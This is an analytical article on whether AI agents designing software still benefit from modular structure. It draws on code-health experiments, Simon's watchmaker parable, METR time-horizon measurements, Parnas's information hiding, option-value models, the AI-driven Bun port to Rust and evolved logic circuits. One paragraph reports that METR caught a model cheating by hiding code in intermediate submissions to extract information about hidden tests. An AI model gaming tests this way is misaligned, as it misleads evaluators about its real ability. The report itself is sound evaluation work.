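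In an August 2026 follow-up by CodeScene and its academic partners, Wirdemann and colleagues had one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, write tests for Python, Java and C++ programs. They judged the tests mainly by planting small bugs in the programs and counting how many the tests caught. Healthier programs got better tests, but the link was weak, with correlations of 0.18 for Python, 0.21 for Java and 0.34 for C++. The Python correlation was based on only 251 programs and was no longer significant after controlling for the number of lines. The least healthy Java and C++ files took up about 45 and 44 per cent more tokens, respectively, than the healthiest. Most of that gap remained between files with the same number of lines, so messy code in those languages fills a context window faster.

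Short contest programs have almost no modules, and the best evidence on larger programs comes from Trivedi and Schmitt. They work for SonarSource, which sells a tool for detecting problems in code, so they too have a commercial interest in the answer. They prepared two versions of each of six programs. Both versions did the same thing and had the same overall architecture, but one had far more of the problems the tool detects. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version and was not told which version it had.

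The agent succeeded about equally often on clean and messy code, with average pass rates of 91.3 and 92.1 per cent. On clean code it read 7.1 per cent fewer tokens and returned 34 per cent less often to files it had already edited. These reductions came mostly from tasks that involved two or more modules, where it read 10.7 per cent fewer tokens and returned to edited files about half as often. On tasks centred on one very complicated function, clean code did not reduce the number of tokens it read, because the tidying had spread the logic over more small functions and the agent had to open more files to follow it. This is like the experiment in which separate methods slowed novices down on easy programs and helped them on hard ones.

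The most expensive attempt at a task typically cost about 2.5 times as much as the cheapest. The clean version of the code needed fewer tokens on only 16 of the 27 tasks designed to be sensitive to cleanliness. One of the clearest gains was a 35 per cent drop in tokens where the tidying had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that each called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the right name and go straight to it.

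Names seem to matter to models at least as much as structure does. Trivedi and Schmitt describe a 2025 experiment by Le and colleagues that replaced the names in a set of classes with uninformative ones. GPT-4o's accuracy in summarising the classes fell from 87.3 per cent to 58.7, although the code behaved as before. In another experiment, on twelve Java classes, changing the names affected nine models' readability ratings more than removing the comments did. Fixing the structural problems that a checking tool had flagged barely affected the ratings.

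None of these experiments compares a modular program with an integral one. Trivedi and Schmitt kept the architecture of each pair the same, so their 7 per cent measures the effect of untidy code within a reasonable design. A more direct test would merge a large program's modules until most changes affected the rest of it, then give an agent the same tasks on both versions. The difference could be much larger than 7 per cent, because the agent could no longer rely on reading only a small part of the program.

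### Has the limit gone, or only moved?

A program of 5,000 lines takes up about 50,000 tokens, so an AI agent can reread all of it before every change, which no person would do. Limited memory alone therefore gives an AI designer little reason to divide a program this small into modules.

For larger programs, the limit has risen more for some abilities than for others. Current models can find a stated fact in hundreds of thousands of tokens, but they are much worse at combining scattered facts or following a long series of changes. Integral designs depend mainly on these weaker abilities, because a change to any part can affect many others. The premise that AI designers have much larger working memories than people is therefore well supported for recall, but much less so for tracking interactions.

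Processing long contexts takes more computation, which also gives AI designers a reason to keep most of a program out of view. Researchers have repeatedly proposed models whose computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the context, but Belcak and colleagues note that developers have never fully adopted them. Simon's point about relative capacity also applies, since people may use AI to build much larger programs.

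Tools can make up for part of the gap, as charts and diagrams do for engineers. An agent can write a script that lists every file that reads a price, and keep only the list in its context. This works well when the list is short, but in an integral program the same kind of script would list most of the program's files.

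## Building and searching in pieces

A designer who could keep an entire design in mind would still make mistakes and have time to try only a few of the possible designs. Both are reasons to work in pieces.

### The two watchmakers

Simon illustrated the effect of mistakes with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the group he is working on.

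Suppose an interruption strikes with probability $p$ each time a watchmaker adds a part. Let $S_n$ be the average number of steps he needs to put $n$ parts together, including the wasted ones. He first needs $S_{n-1}$ steps to assemble all but the last part, and then one step to add it. With probability $p$, an interruption ruins that step and he has to do everything again:

$$S_n = S_{n-1} + 1 + p\,S_n$$

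Since no parts take no steps, $S_0 = 0$, and the solution is

$$S_n = \frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}$$

If each step has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted, Tempus needs an average of 2,316,257 steps to finish a watch. Hora has to complete 111 groups of ten (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself). Each group takes 10.57 steps on average, so he needs about 1,174 steps in all. Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long.

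Simon's own figure was 4,000, which he got by multiplying three ratios. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every one that Tempus completes, Tempus loses about 100 parts to each interruption and Hora about five, and Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. The product is about 3,600, which Simon rounded up. *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer 1996), a set of notes for an MIT course, traces an error in this calculation to the ratio of 100 to five. In effect, Simon counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts, but nine out of ten of them succeed, and those take ten steps. Correcting this doubles Hora's time and halves the ratio of Tempus's time to Hora's.

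Simon warned against taking his numbers seriously. He was mainly trying to explain how evolution could produce complex organisms in the time available, and he thought his assumptions understated the advantage of building in stages.

### More reliable watchmakers

Hora's advantage depends on how often the phone rings. At one interruption per 10,000 steps, Tempus needs about 1,052 steps and Hora about 1,111, because Hora spends 110 steps joining his groups. They break even at about one interruption per 5,000 steps ($p \approx 0.0002$). But if the watch has 100,000 parts, Tempus falls far behind again.

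| Parts ($n$) | Interruption probability ($p$) | $n \times p$ | Tempus's steps | Hora's steps | Tempus ÷ Hora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 10 | 220 million | 111,000 | 1,980 |

The ratio depends almost entirely on $n \times p$. If a watchmaker becomes a hundred times more reliable but takes on watches with a hundred times as many parts, the ratio barely changes. Simon similarly compared the mind's capacity with the size of the problems it faces.

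Hora loses in the third row only because his groups are too small for such a quiet workshop. If he built ten groups of 100 parts and then joined them, he would need about 1,015 steps and beat Tempus. With groups of $s$ parts, joining adds roughly $1/s$ steps per part, and interruptions waste roughly $sp/2$. The sum is smallest when

$$s \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{p}}$$

which is 14 parts at $p = 0.01$ and 141 at $p = 0.0001$. So when a designer becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best module becomes about ten times larger. Modules disappear only if the whole system is small enough to be one module. On this model, reliable AI designers would build with fewer and larger modules than people do.

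Hora's advantage in the parable comes from stable intermediate stages, and modules are only one way to get them. If Tempus had a clamp that held his unfinished watch together, he would need 1,010 steps even with a phone call every hundred steps, which is fewer than Hora needs. Coding agents already have something like a clamp, because the files they have written stay on disk when they stop and version control lets them return to any earlier state. Interruptions alone therefore give an AI agent little reason to build in modules.

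Mistakes are different, because the designer often doesn't notice them, and saving a faulty program also saves the fault. Suppose each part of a watch has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault, and the watchmaker can test only the finished watch. It will pass about once in 23,000 attempts, and a failure gives no clue about which part is to blame. A ten-part group passes nine times out of ten, and a failure narrows the search to ten parts. But this works only if the group does something that the watchmaker can test separately. Thompson's evolved circuit has no such group for timing, so an engineer could only test whether the whole circuit told the two tones apart.

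Saltzer adds that the pressure Simon described acts on systems that have had time to evolve, and that it may not yet have shaped a newly designed system. His examples include MS-DOS, which had almost no hierarchy at first, although Windows later added some. New programs written by AI agents could likewise lack modules for a while, and this would not show that AI designers can do without them.

### How much an AI agent can finish in one go

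The best-known estimates of how reliably AI agents work come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than the expert on the tasks they complete. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

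METR counts work as a single task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The time horizon is therefore an estimate of how much connected work an agent can finish in one go, which makes it a rough guide to how large an AI designer's modules could be.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

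The watchmaker model applies directly if errors strike at a constant rate. An agent with a horizon of $h$ hours would then finish a task of $t$ hours with probability

$$P(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

An agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete a ten-week task once in 1,024 attempts on average. If it could divide the task into ten one-week pieces and test each one, it would need an average of two attempts per piece, or 20 one-week attempts instead of 1,024 ten-week attempts. With longer horizons, the same problem would arise in larger projects. A team of 500 people does about a million hours of work in a year, and at the current doubling rate, the horizon would take more than four years to reach a million hours.

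The assumption of a constant error rate is wrong in at least one way, because failures are concentrated in particular tasks. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the horizon of GPT-5, a model from August 2025. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were like a coin toss, GPT-5 would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64. Most of the failures therefore came from something the agent couldn't do rather than from random slips. Dividing a task doesn't remove a step the agent can't do, but it can show which step that is, so that a person or a different model can take it over.

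OpenAI's internal data support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. At a constant error rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, reducing 46 per cent to about 21. The actual drop was smaller, so assuming a constant rate overstates how much length reduces success, at least for these tasks. The mix of work may explain part of the result, since the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for running models.

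The OpenAI figures also show success rates falling to 50% on tasks of about three hours, less than a tenth of the working week that the METR update suggests. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart dramatically overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that its human testers lack the background of a regular employee. In ordinary engineering, then, an agent probably fails on shorter tasks than its published horizon implies, which strengthens the case for dividing work into small pieces.

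The published horizons are also uncertain measurements. In the version of the test that METR used until this autumn, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and METR marked any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent (METR, 2026). The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, but a difference of a few hours between two models' horizons still means little.

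Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Cheating would also undermine Hora's method, which works only if a group that passes its test is sound.

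### Searching in blocks

Simon's other illustration, about search, is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, he needs only about 500, or 50 per dial.

The same holds for a design with thirty yes-or-no choices, which has $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, possible versions. If the choices fall into three blocks of ten that don't affect each other, the designer can search each block separately:

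$$3 \times 2^{10} = 3{,}072$$

These 3,072 trials find the same best design as the billion would have. The saving does not depend on memory, so any designer who has to test things can benefit from it.

Faster computers reduce the need for blocks only modestly, because each extra choice doubles the number of combinations. A million times more computing power lets a designer exhaustively search a block with only about 20 more choices. A trillion tests can cover a block of about 40 choices, and a billion billion can cover about 60. If those 60 choices formed two independent blocks of 30, about two billion tests would be enough.

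Designers seldom search exhaustively. Simon noted that problem solvers use rules of thumb to decide which paths to try first, and repeat what worked on similar problems. A language model trained on a lot of code has plenty of such experience and often writes a workable program on the first attempt. For familiar problems, blocks therefore help much less than these counts suggest. The counts are more relevant to new problems, where experience is a poor guide and the designer has to try things out.

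Real blocks are rarely independent, but a few links between them do limited harm. Suppose three of the thirty choices affect every block, and the other 27 form three blocks of nine. The designer can search the blocks separately for each of the eight combinations of shared choices, which takes $8 \times 3 \times 2^9 = 12{,}288$ trials and still finds the best design. Moving more choices from the blocks to the shared group adds trials. With 15 shared choices and three blocks of five, the search takes about three million.

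### When the blocks interact

A designer who ignores the links between blocks can get stuck. For example, the designers of a car with a combustion engine and a fuel tank might consider switching to an electric motor and a battery. Neither new part works without the other, so a team that changes one part at a time will reject both, even if the fully electric car would be better. The existing design is a local peak, meaning that no single change improves it.

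The biologist Stuart Kauffman studied this problem with NK models. In these models, a design consists of $N$ yes-or-no choices, and the value of each depends on its own setting and on the settings of $K$ others. The modeller draws these values at random, and the design's score is their average. If $K$ is zero, the designer can improve each choice separately and will always reach the best design. As $K$ grows, there are more local peaks, which are designs that no single change can improve, and a designer who makes one change at a time is more likely to stop at a poor one.

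Kauffman linked the choices at random, but Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, gave their problem a modular structure and asked what happens when designers guess that structure wrongly. Their problem had 30 choices in five true modules of six, with strong links inside each module and a few weak ones between neighbouring modules. The simulated designers divided the choices into anything from one to 30 modules of equal size. In each period, every module's team picked one of its choices at random, tried reversing it, and kept the change if the module's own score improved. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each design 100 times, for 100 periods each time.

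Designs with the correct five modules reached an average score of 0.680, compared with about 0.5 for a random design. An undivided design reached 0.663. Designs with 30 modules, one for each choice, did much worse. Their scores fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 because each team made changes that improved its own choice but made other teams' choices worse. Three or six modules did about as well as five, so small errors in the number of modules made little difference.

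Too many modules therefore hurt more than too few, and the undivided design was mostly slow. It tried one change per period, while the five-module design tried five. After 1,000 periods the undivided design had reached 0.685, slightly above the score at which the five-module design had levelled off, even though the problem was nearly decomposable and so well suited to modules. This weakens the case for modules for an AI designer that can run ten times as many trials, at least in systems as small as 30 choices.

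Modules brought a further gain when designers could copy them from one another. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, ten firms worked on the same problem, and each could replace a module with a better version from another firm. Five-module designs reached a score of 0.718, while most of the others ended between 0.69 and 0.71, and scores were higher with 100 firms. Human organisations can rarely afford to develop many versions within a single project. Intel and Hewlett-Packard, for example, backed only one design for the Itanium processor, at an estimated cost of $5 billion. If AI agents can cheaply produce a hundred versions of a program, they might gain more from interchangeable modules than human teams do. In the simulation, though, copying helped very little when designs had 15 or 30 modules, because changes inside modules and copying between firms kept undoing each other.

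The Itanium project also shows how dividing a system into the wrong modules fails. Up to 500 engineers worked on the chip, in separate groups that didn't know exactly how their pieces would fit together. When they first combined the modules in 1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically, and Intel had to adopt a new manufacturing process to shrink it. When the engineers then tried to speed up slow signals, a change to one module could force several hundred other people to rework theirs.

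More computing power won't make it easy to find the right division. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite work showing that designing large interacting systems is NP-complete, so no known method reliably finds the best answer without taking impractically long as the system grows. They describe any choice of modules as a guess. A bad guess may go unnoticed for a long time, as it did at Intel, so an AI designer can't easily learn from quick automatic tests where the boundaries should go. Current models are weakest at this kind of decision. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

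## Designing for changes that have not happened yet

Simon's watchmakers never had to change the design of their watches. Most software keeps changing for as long as people use it, because customers want new features, data outgrows the memory set aside for it, and laws and machines change. Designers have to choose module boundaries before they know which changes will come. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed that each module should hide one design decision that is likely to change, a rule he called information hiding.

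### The index program

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) illustrates the rule with a program that builds an index. The program takes lines of text, such as book titles, and makes all the "circular shifts" of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end. "Cats chase mice" becomes "chase mice Cats" and then "mice Cats chase". The program then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a title under any of its words.

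Parnas thought most programmers would draw a flowchart and turn each step into a module. The input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, four characters to a slot. The shift module makes a table of where each shift begins, the alphabetizer makes a sorted version of that table, and the output module prints the result. A fifth module runs the other four in order. The modules share these tables, so their programmers have to know how the tables are laid out.

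His alternative has six modules. A line-storage module keeps the text, and the other modules can reach the text only by calling its functions, such as one that returns the third character of the second word of line five. The input module passes its lines to line storage. The circular shifter has similar functions, so other modules can read a shift as if it were a stored line, whether or not the program has stored it. The alphabetizer has a function that returns the shift at any given position in alphabetical order. The output and control modules do much the same jobs as before.

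Parnas then listed five decisions that might well change. The table counts the modules that a programmer would have to edit for each.

| Decision that changes | Modules edited, division by steps | Modules edited, division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | 5 | 1 |
| Packing four characters to a slot | 5 | 1 |
| Making a table of shifts instead of storing them in full | 3 | 1 |
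| Sorting everything once, before printing | at least 2 | 1 |

The two fives come from Parnas's statement that every module would change, except possibly the control module. The fifth decision affects other modules in the first design because the output module needs a finished list. In the second design, no other module can detect when the sorting happens, so the alphabetizer could sort a little at a time as the output module requests entries. If each decision changes once, the programmer makes at least 16 module edits in the first design and five in the second.

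The comparison favours the second design partly because Parnas drew its boundaries around decisions he expected to change. If the customer instead wants a page number next to each entry, the first design's input module can store the page numbers in a new table and its output module can look them up, because the table of shifts already records which line each shift came from. The second design needs changes to at least three modules (input, line storage and output). Parnas found a related mistake in his own design, where he had specified that the circular shifter must deliver the shifts in a particular order, which ruled out a version that produced them already sorted.

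A good division can still help with changes that nobody planned. Parnas (1971), an earlier technical report with the same title, describes a translator for programs made of rules that find a pattern in a string of text and replace it. Such a translator can either apply the rules directly or first turn them into machine code, and programmers normally divide these two kinds of translator into modules differently. Parnas's team had divided theirs so that each module hid a design decision, with separate modules for storing the rules, interpreting them, choosing the next one and changing the string. They found that they could switch from one kind to the other mainly by changing the module that interpreted the rules, although they hadn't planned for this.

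### Which benefits need a human reader

Parnas listed three benefits that people expected from modular programming. Development should be faster because separate groups can work with little communication, the product should be more flexible because a drastic change to one module needn't affect the others, and the system should be easier to understand because people can study it one module at a time. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) gives almost the same list for engineering in general: parallel work, accommodating future uncertainty and making complexity manageable.

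Only the third benefit depends on human understanding, and Parnas had the least evidence for it. He argued that understanding the output module of the first design required knowing something about three of the others. He called his claim that the second design avoided this problem "my subjective judgment". The gain in flexibility is measured by counting edits, and the count is the same whether a person or an AI makes them. An AI designer therefore has the same reason as Parnas to hide decisions, as long as editing and checking a module takes effort.

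Flexibility is worth building in only if something is going to change. Heydari, Mosleh and Dalili (2016) argue in *From Modular to Distributed Open Architectures* that the most integral design is the most valuable one for a system with one customer, one purpose and no uncertainty. Modularity becomes more valuable as requirements vary over time or between customers. Their example is the processor, which is integrated into a smartphone but can be replaced by the owner of a desktop computer. These pressures come from a system's users and surroundings, so they would also act on an AI designer.

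### Modules as options

Parnas counted what a modular design saves when a change becomes necessary. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, in their book *Design Rules* (2000), looked at changes that designers choose to make in the hope of an improvement. They treated each module as an option, meaning the right but not the obligation to do something. A team that has redesigned a module can keep the new version if it is better and the old one if it isn't.

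In an undivided system, a redesign replaces everything at once. A new version of an invoicing program might calculate prices faster but print worse invoices, and the owner has to accept or reject the changes together. With separate modules, the owner can use the new price calculation with the old printing code.

The size of this advantage follows from a short calculation. Suppose that redesigning the whole system changes its value by a random amount $X$, which follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the owner keeps the new design only when it is better, the expected gain is

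$$E[\max(X, 0)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

Now divide the system into $m$ equal modules whose redesigns succeed or fail independently. The variances of independent parts add up, so each module has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Redesigning each module once gives an expected total gain of

$$m \times 0.4\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}} = 0.4\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

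which is $\sqrt{m}$ times the gain from the undivided system. With 25 modules, one round of redesigns is worth five times as much, although the designers have written no more code.

This result depends on what Baldwin and Clark call conservation of variance, the assumption that dividing a system leaves its total variance unchanged. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, point out that other common models of value don't divide so neatly. Independence matters even more. If the results of any two modules have a correlation of $\rho$, for example because both depend on demand for the whole product, the advantage shrinks to

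$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, a system of 25 modules is worth about 2.1 times as much as an undivided one, and adding more modules cannot raise that ratio above 2.24.

### What the options cost

Modules can work together only if their designers all follow certain shared decisions, which Baldwin and Clark call design rules. Gamba and Fusari note that the cost of these rules usually rises with the number of modules. Suppose $\sigma$ is €100,000 and each module after the first adds €4,000 to the cost of the rules. The undivided system gains about €40,000 from one redesign. With 25 modules, the gain is about €199,000 and the rules cost €96,000, leaving about €103,000, the highest net value for any number of modules. With 100 modules, the rules cost €396,000 and the net value is only about €3,000.

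Testing costs money too. If nobody can test a module on its own, every new version needs a test of the whole system. At €4,000 per test, the best number of modules in this example falls from 25 to six.

Replacing one module may also force changes in others. Cai and Sullivan (2005), in *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, found that Baldwin and Clark's model left out these indirect effects when calculating the cost of swapping a module. They had written a tool that takes a logical description of a design and works out which decisions depend on which. When they ran it on Parnas's index program, they found dependencies missing from their own published matrix. If researchers can overlook dependencies in a program that Parnas said a good programmer could write in a week or two, designers of larger systems will probably also underestimate the cost of swapping modules.

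Baldwin and Clark's worked example, *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, includes some of these costs. The value of a module's options depends on its technical potential, the cost of experimenting on it and how visible it is to other modules. A module with great potential may therefore not be worth redesigning if much of the system depends on its details.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

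Both arguments assume that rewriting code takes enough time or money to limit how often people do it. A recent project suggests that this is becoming less true. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and other software, including Anthropic's Claude Code, depends on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used AI agents to translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making Anthropic's models look good.

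Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files, not counting comments, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it to Rust. He did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, running up to 64 agents at once. At Anthropic's customer prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

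Sumner spent about three hours working with Claude to decide how to translate each common pattern of Zig code, and Claude wrote a guide from the results. He had agents list which part of the program should own each piece of memory, and tried the method on three files before starting on the rest. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for errors, and a fourth corrected them. The guide and the memory list served as design rules, because agents working on separate files had to make the same choices for the files to fit together.

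Gergely's newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* attributes the rewrite's success partly to an engineer who knew the code very well and an extremely robust test suite. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run against the finished program, so the same tests worked for both the original and the Rust version. On one Linux system, they made about 1.39 million checks. By Gergely's account, writing the code took about two days, and getting the tests to pass took about twice as long.

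### Did the port keep the modules?

Under the porting guide, reproduced in *Bun (the js runtime) is being vibe-ported from zig to rust* (2026), agents put each Rust file in the same folder as its Zig original and, with a few exceptions, gave it the same name. Sumner wanted to keep the same architecture, and he reports that to his team the new code feels very similar to the old.

The port changed the program's structure above the level of files. The Zig compiler had treated the whole program as a single unit. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 units, called crates, so that it would compile faster. *Bun Is Being Ported From Zig to Rust* (2026) gives part of the guide's map from the old Zig groupings to the new crates. Rust doesn't allow crates to depend on one another in a loop, and the old code had many such loops. Sumner had one group of agents decide where the tangled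 code should go and another move it. Once they had broken the loops, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed crate by crate. During this work, Sumner (2026) wrote in a social media post that the layering was one of the tricky things about the port.

The port therefore made at least one kind of boundary stricter. If any unit may depend on any other, the propagation cost can reach 100 per cent, but among 100 crates without loops it can't exceed 50.5 per cent when measured crate by crate. Sumner doesn't report a coupling measure for either version, and there can still be loops inside a crate, so the improvement may be small. He added the boundaries to reduce compile time, which would matter just as much if no person ever read the code. However, he made that choice himself and told the agents to preserve the rest of the design, so the port is weak evidence of what structure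 AI agents would choose. It is also weak evidence of how agents cope with a long series of changes to their own code, because it was a single change to code that humans designed.

### The saving on each change

Parnas's index program needed 11 fewer module edits in the second design, and the value of that saving depends on what an edit costs. Sumner's port cost about 31 cents per line of Zig, so at 200 lines a module, rewriting 11 modules from scratch would cost about $700. Human labour costs more, but perhaps only about three times as much. Gergely compares the port's $165,000 cost to one year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier American company, and Sumner's alternative was three engineers for a year. The larger gain was in time, since the port took 11 days, about one thirty-third of a year.

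Code that takes little effort to write can still contain mistakes. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and failed after it, and says his team has fixed them all. One came from a line of Zig that both checked a result and added a file to a list. Released versions of the program omit the equivalent Rust check, so they never added the file, and live reloading broke for some projects. Even after review and testing, the port had about one known regression for every 76 files. If that rate applied to ordinary changes, a change to five files would break something about once in 15 times, compared with once in 76 for a change to one file. Hiding decisions so that changes touch fewer files would therefore still reduce errors, even if writing the code took no effort.

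Faster rewriting may further weaken Parnas's advice by letting designers wait. Cai and Sullivan describe two engineers who wanted to restructure a tool to speed up later work, but whose managers refused because it would interrupt the flow of paid improvements. If agents can restructure a program in days, its owners can leave it tangled until a change requires better boundaries, so they don't have to guess in advance which decisions to hide.

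The developer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly said that programming languages used to lock projects in, but that Bun could now probably move to any language in a week or two.

But this was possible only because of information hiding at Bun's outer edge. Programs that run on Bun depend on what it does, not on the language it is written in, so Sumner could replace its internal code while the tests checked that its external behavior stayed the same. He couldn't have rewritten the programs of everyone who uses Bun, which has more than 22 million downloads a month. AI makes it easier to change an interface when one owner controls the code on both sides, but helps much less when other people have built on it. An AI designer who relied on being able to rewrite code easily might therefore keep strict boundaries around a program but looser ones inside it.

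### More attempts per module

The calculation above suggests that easy rewriting doesn't weaken the option argument, even though it lets designers redesign the whole system many times instead of improving it piece by piece. Suppose the designers make $k$ independent attempts at each module and keep the best one, or the old version if none is better. The table gives the expected gain as a multiple of $\sigma$, ignoring costs.

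| Attempts ($k$) | Undivided system | 25 modules | 100 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.99 | 3.99 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.69 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 | 32.4 |

More attempts multiply the gain by the same factor in every column, so 25 modules still gain five times as much as an undivided system, and the absolute difference grows. The returns from extra attempts also diminish rapidly. Matching the gain from one attempt at each of 25 modules takes about 27 attempts at the undivided system, which would cost about $4.5 million for a program the size of Bun at Sumner's prices. Matching one attempt at each of 100 modules takes about 18,000 attempts, or $3 billion.

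Testing costs could reverse the effect of extra attempts on the best number of modules. In the earlier example with €4,000 design rules and no testing costs, going from one attempt per module to ten raises the best number from 25 to about 370. If every attempt needs a €4,000 test of the whole system, the same change lowers the best number from six to three, because ten attempts at each module require ten times as many tests. Cheap rewriting therefore strengthens the case for modules if agents can test each module separately, and weakens it if they can't.

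Repeated attempts by the same AI model may also be very similar, as GPT-5's often were on METR's tasks, so ten attempts by one model are probably less useful than ten independent ones. This reduces the gain for undivided and modular systems, and using several different models would help both.

The model also assumes that designers of an undivided system always redesign all of it. But even without modules, an agent can make one small change, test the whole system and keep the change only if the result improves. Ethiraj and Levinthal do conclude that too much integration can slow adaptation and lock designers into an inferior design too early. Still, for a program that agents can test as a whole quickly and with few resources, the advantage of modules is probably smaller than the table suggests.

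## Modular structure that evolves without a designer

Parnas's programmers could think ahead about which decisions were likely to change. Living things evolved without such foresight, yet they are largely modular, with separate organs, groups of genes that work together, and proteins built from distinct sections. Researchers can find out which pressures produce modules without a designer by simulating evolution on a computer and adding one pressure at a time, which nobody can do with human engineers.

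Simulated evolution doesn't usually produce modules. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, explain that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform slightly better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there are so many ways to add a link between two modules that one of them almost always improves the score.

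### Two goals with shared parts

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon of the Weizmann Institute found a condition under which modules do appear. They used a genetic algorithm to evolve logic circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise, and engineers can build any logic circuit from such gates. The circuits had four inputs, and their goal was

$$G_1 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ AND } (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

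where XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The algorithm started from random circuits and repeatedly mutated them and kept the best. With this goal held constant, it typically produced compact circuits without separate parts for the two XORs. The example that Kashtan and colleagues show has 10 gates.

Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between $G_1$ and a second goal:

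$$G_2 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ OR } (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

They called these modularly varying goals, because each new goal combines the same subgoals in a different way. The circuits became modular. One example has 11 gates in three modules, two that each compute an XOR and a third that combines their results with AND or OR, depending on the current goal. After each switch, mutations that rewired the modules spread quickly through the population.

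A small design shows why this rewiring can be quick. The two XOR modules output $a$ and $b$, and the last module has three gates, the third of which takes the outputs of the other two. If one of those two gates receives $a$ on both inputs and the other receives $b$ on both, the module computes OR. If both gates receive $a$ and $b$, it computes AND, so the two versions differ by only two wires. When the goal changes from AND to OR, the circuit is right for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. Moving one wire raises this to 12 and moving the other raises it to 16, so selection favours each step. In a non-modular circuit, a mutation that helps one subgoal may disrupt the other.

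Modularity adds at most one gate here. An XOR takes four NAND gates and an AND takes two, so an engineer could also meet the constant goal with 10 gates in separate modules. The evolved circuit's tangled structure therefore saved no gates. Evolution probably produced it because modular circuits were rare among those that performed well.

Kashtan and Alon got similar results with neural networks and with the folded structure of RNA molecules. Varying the goal also made evolution faster. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, measured speed as the number of generations a random population needs to reach a goal. For logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the number of generations needed under a constant goal. So a goal that takes ten times as long as another when held constant takes only about twice as long when goals vary.

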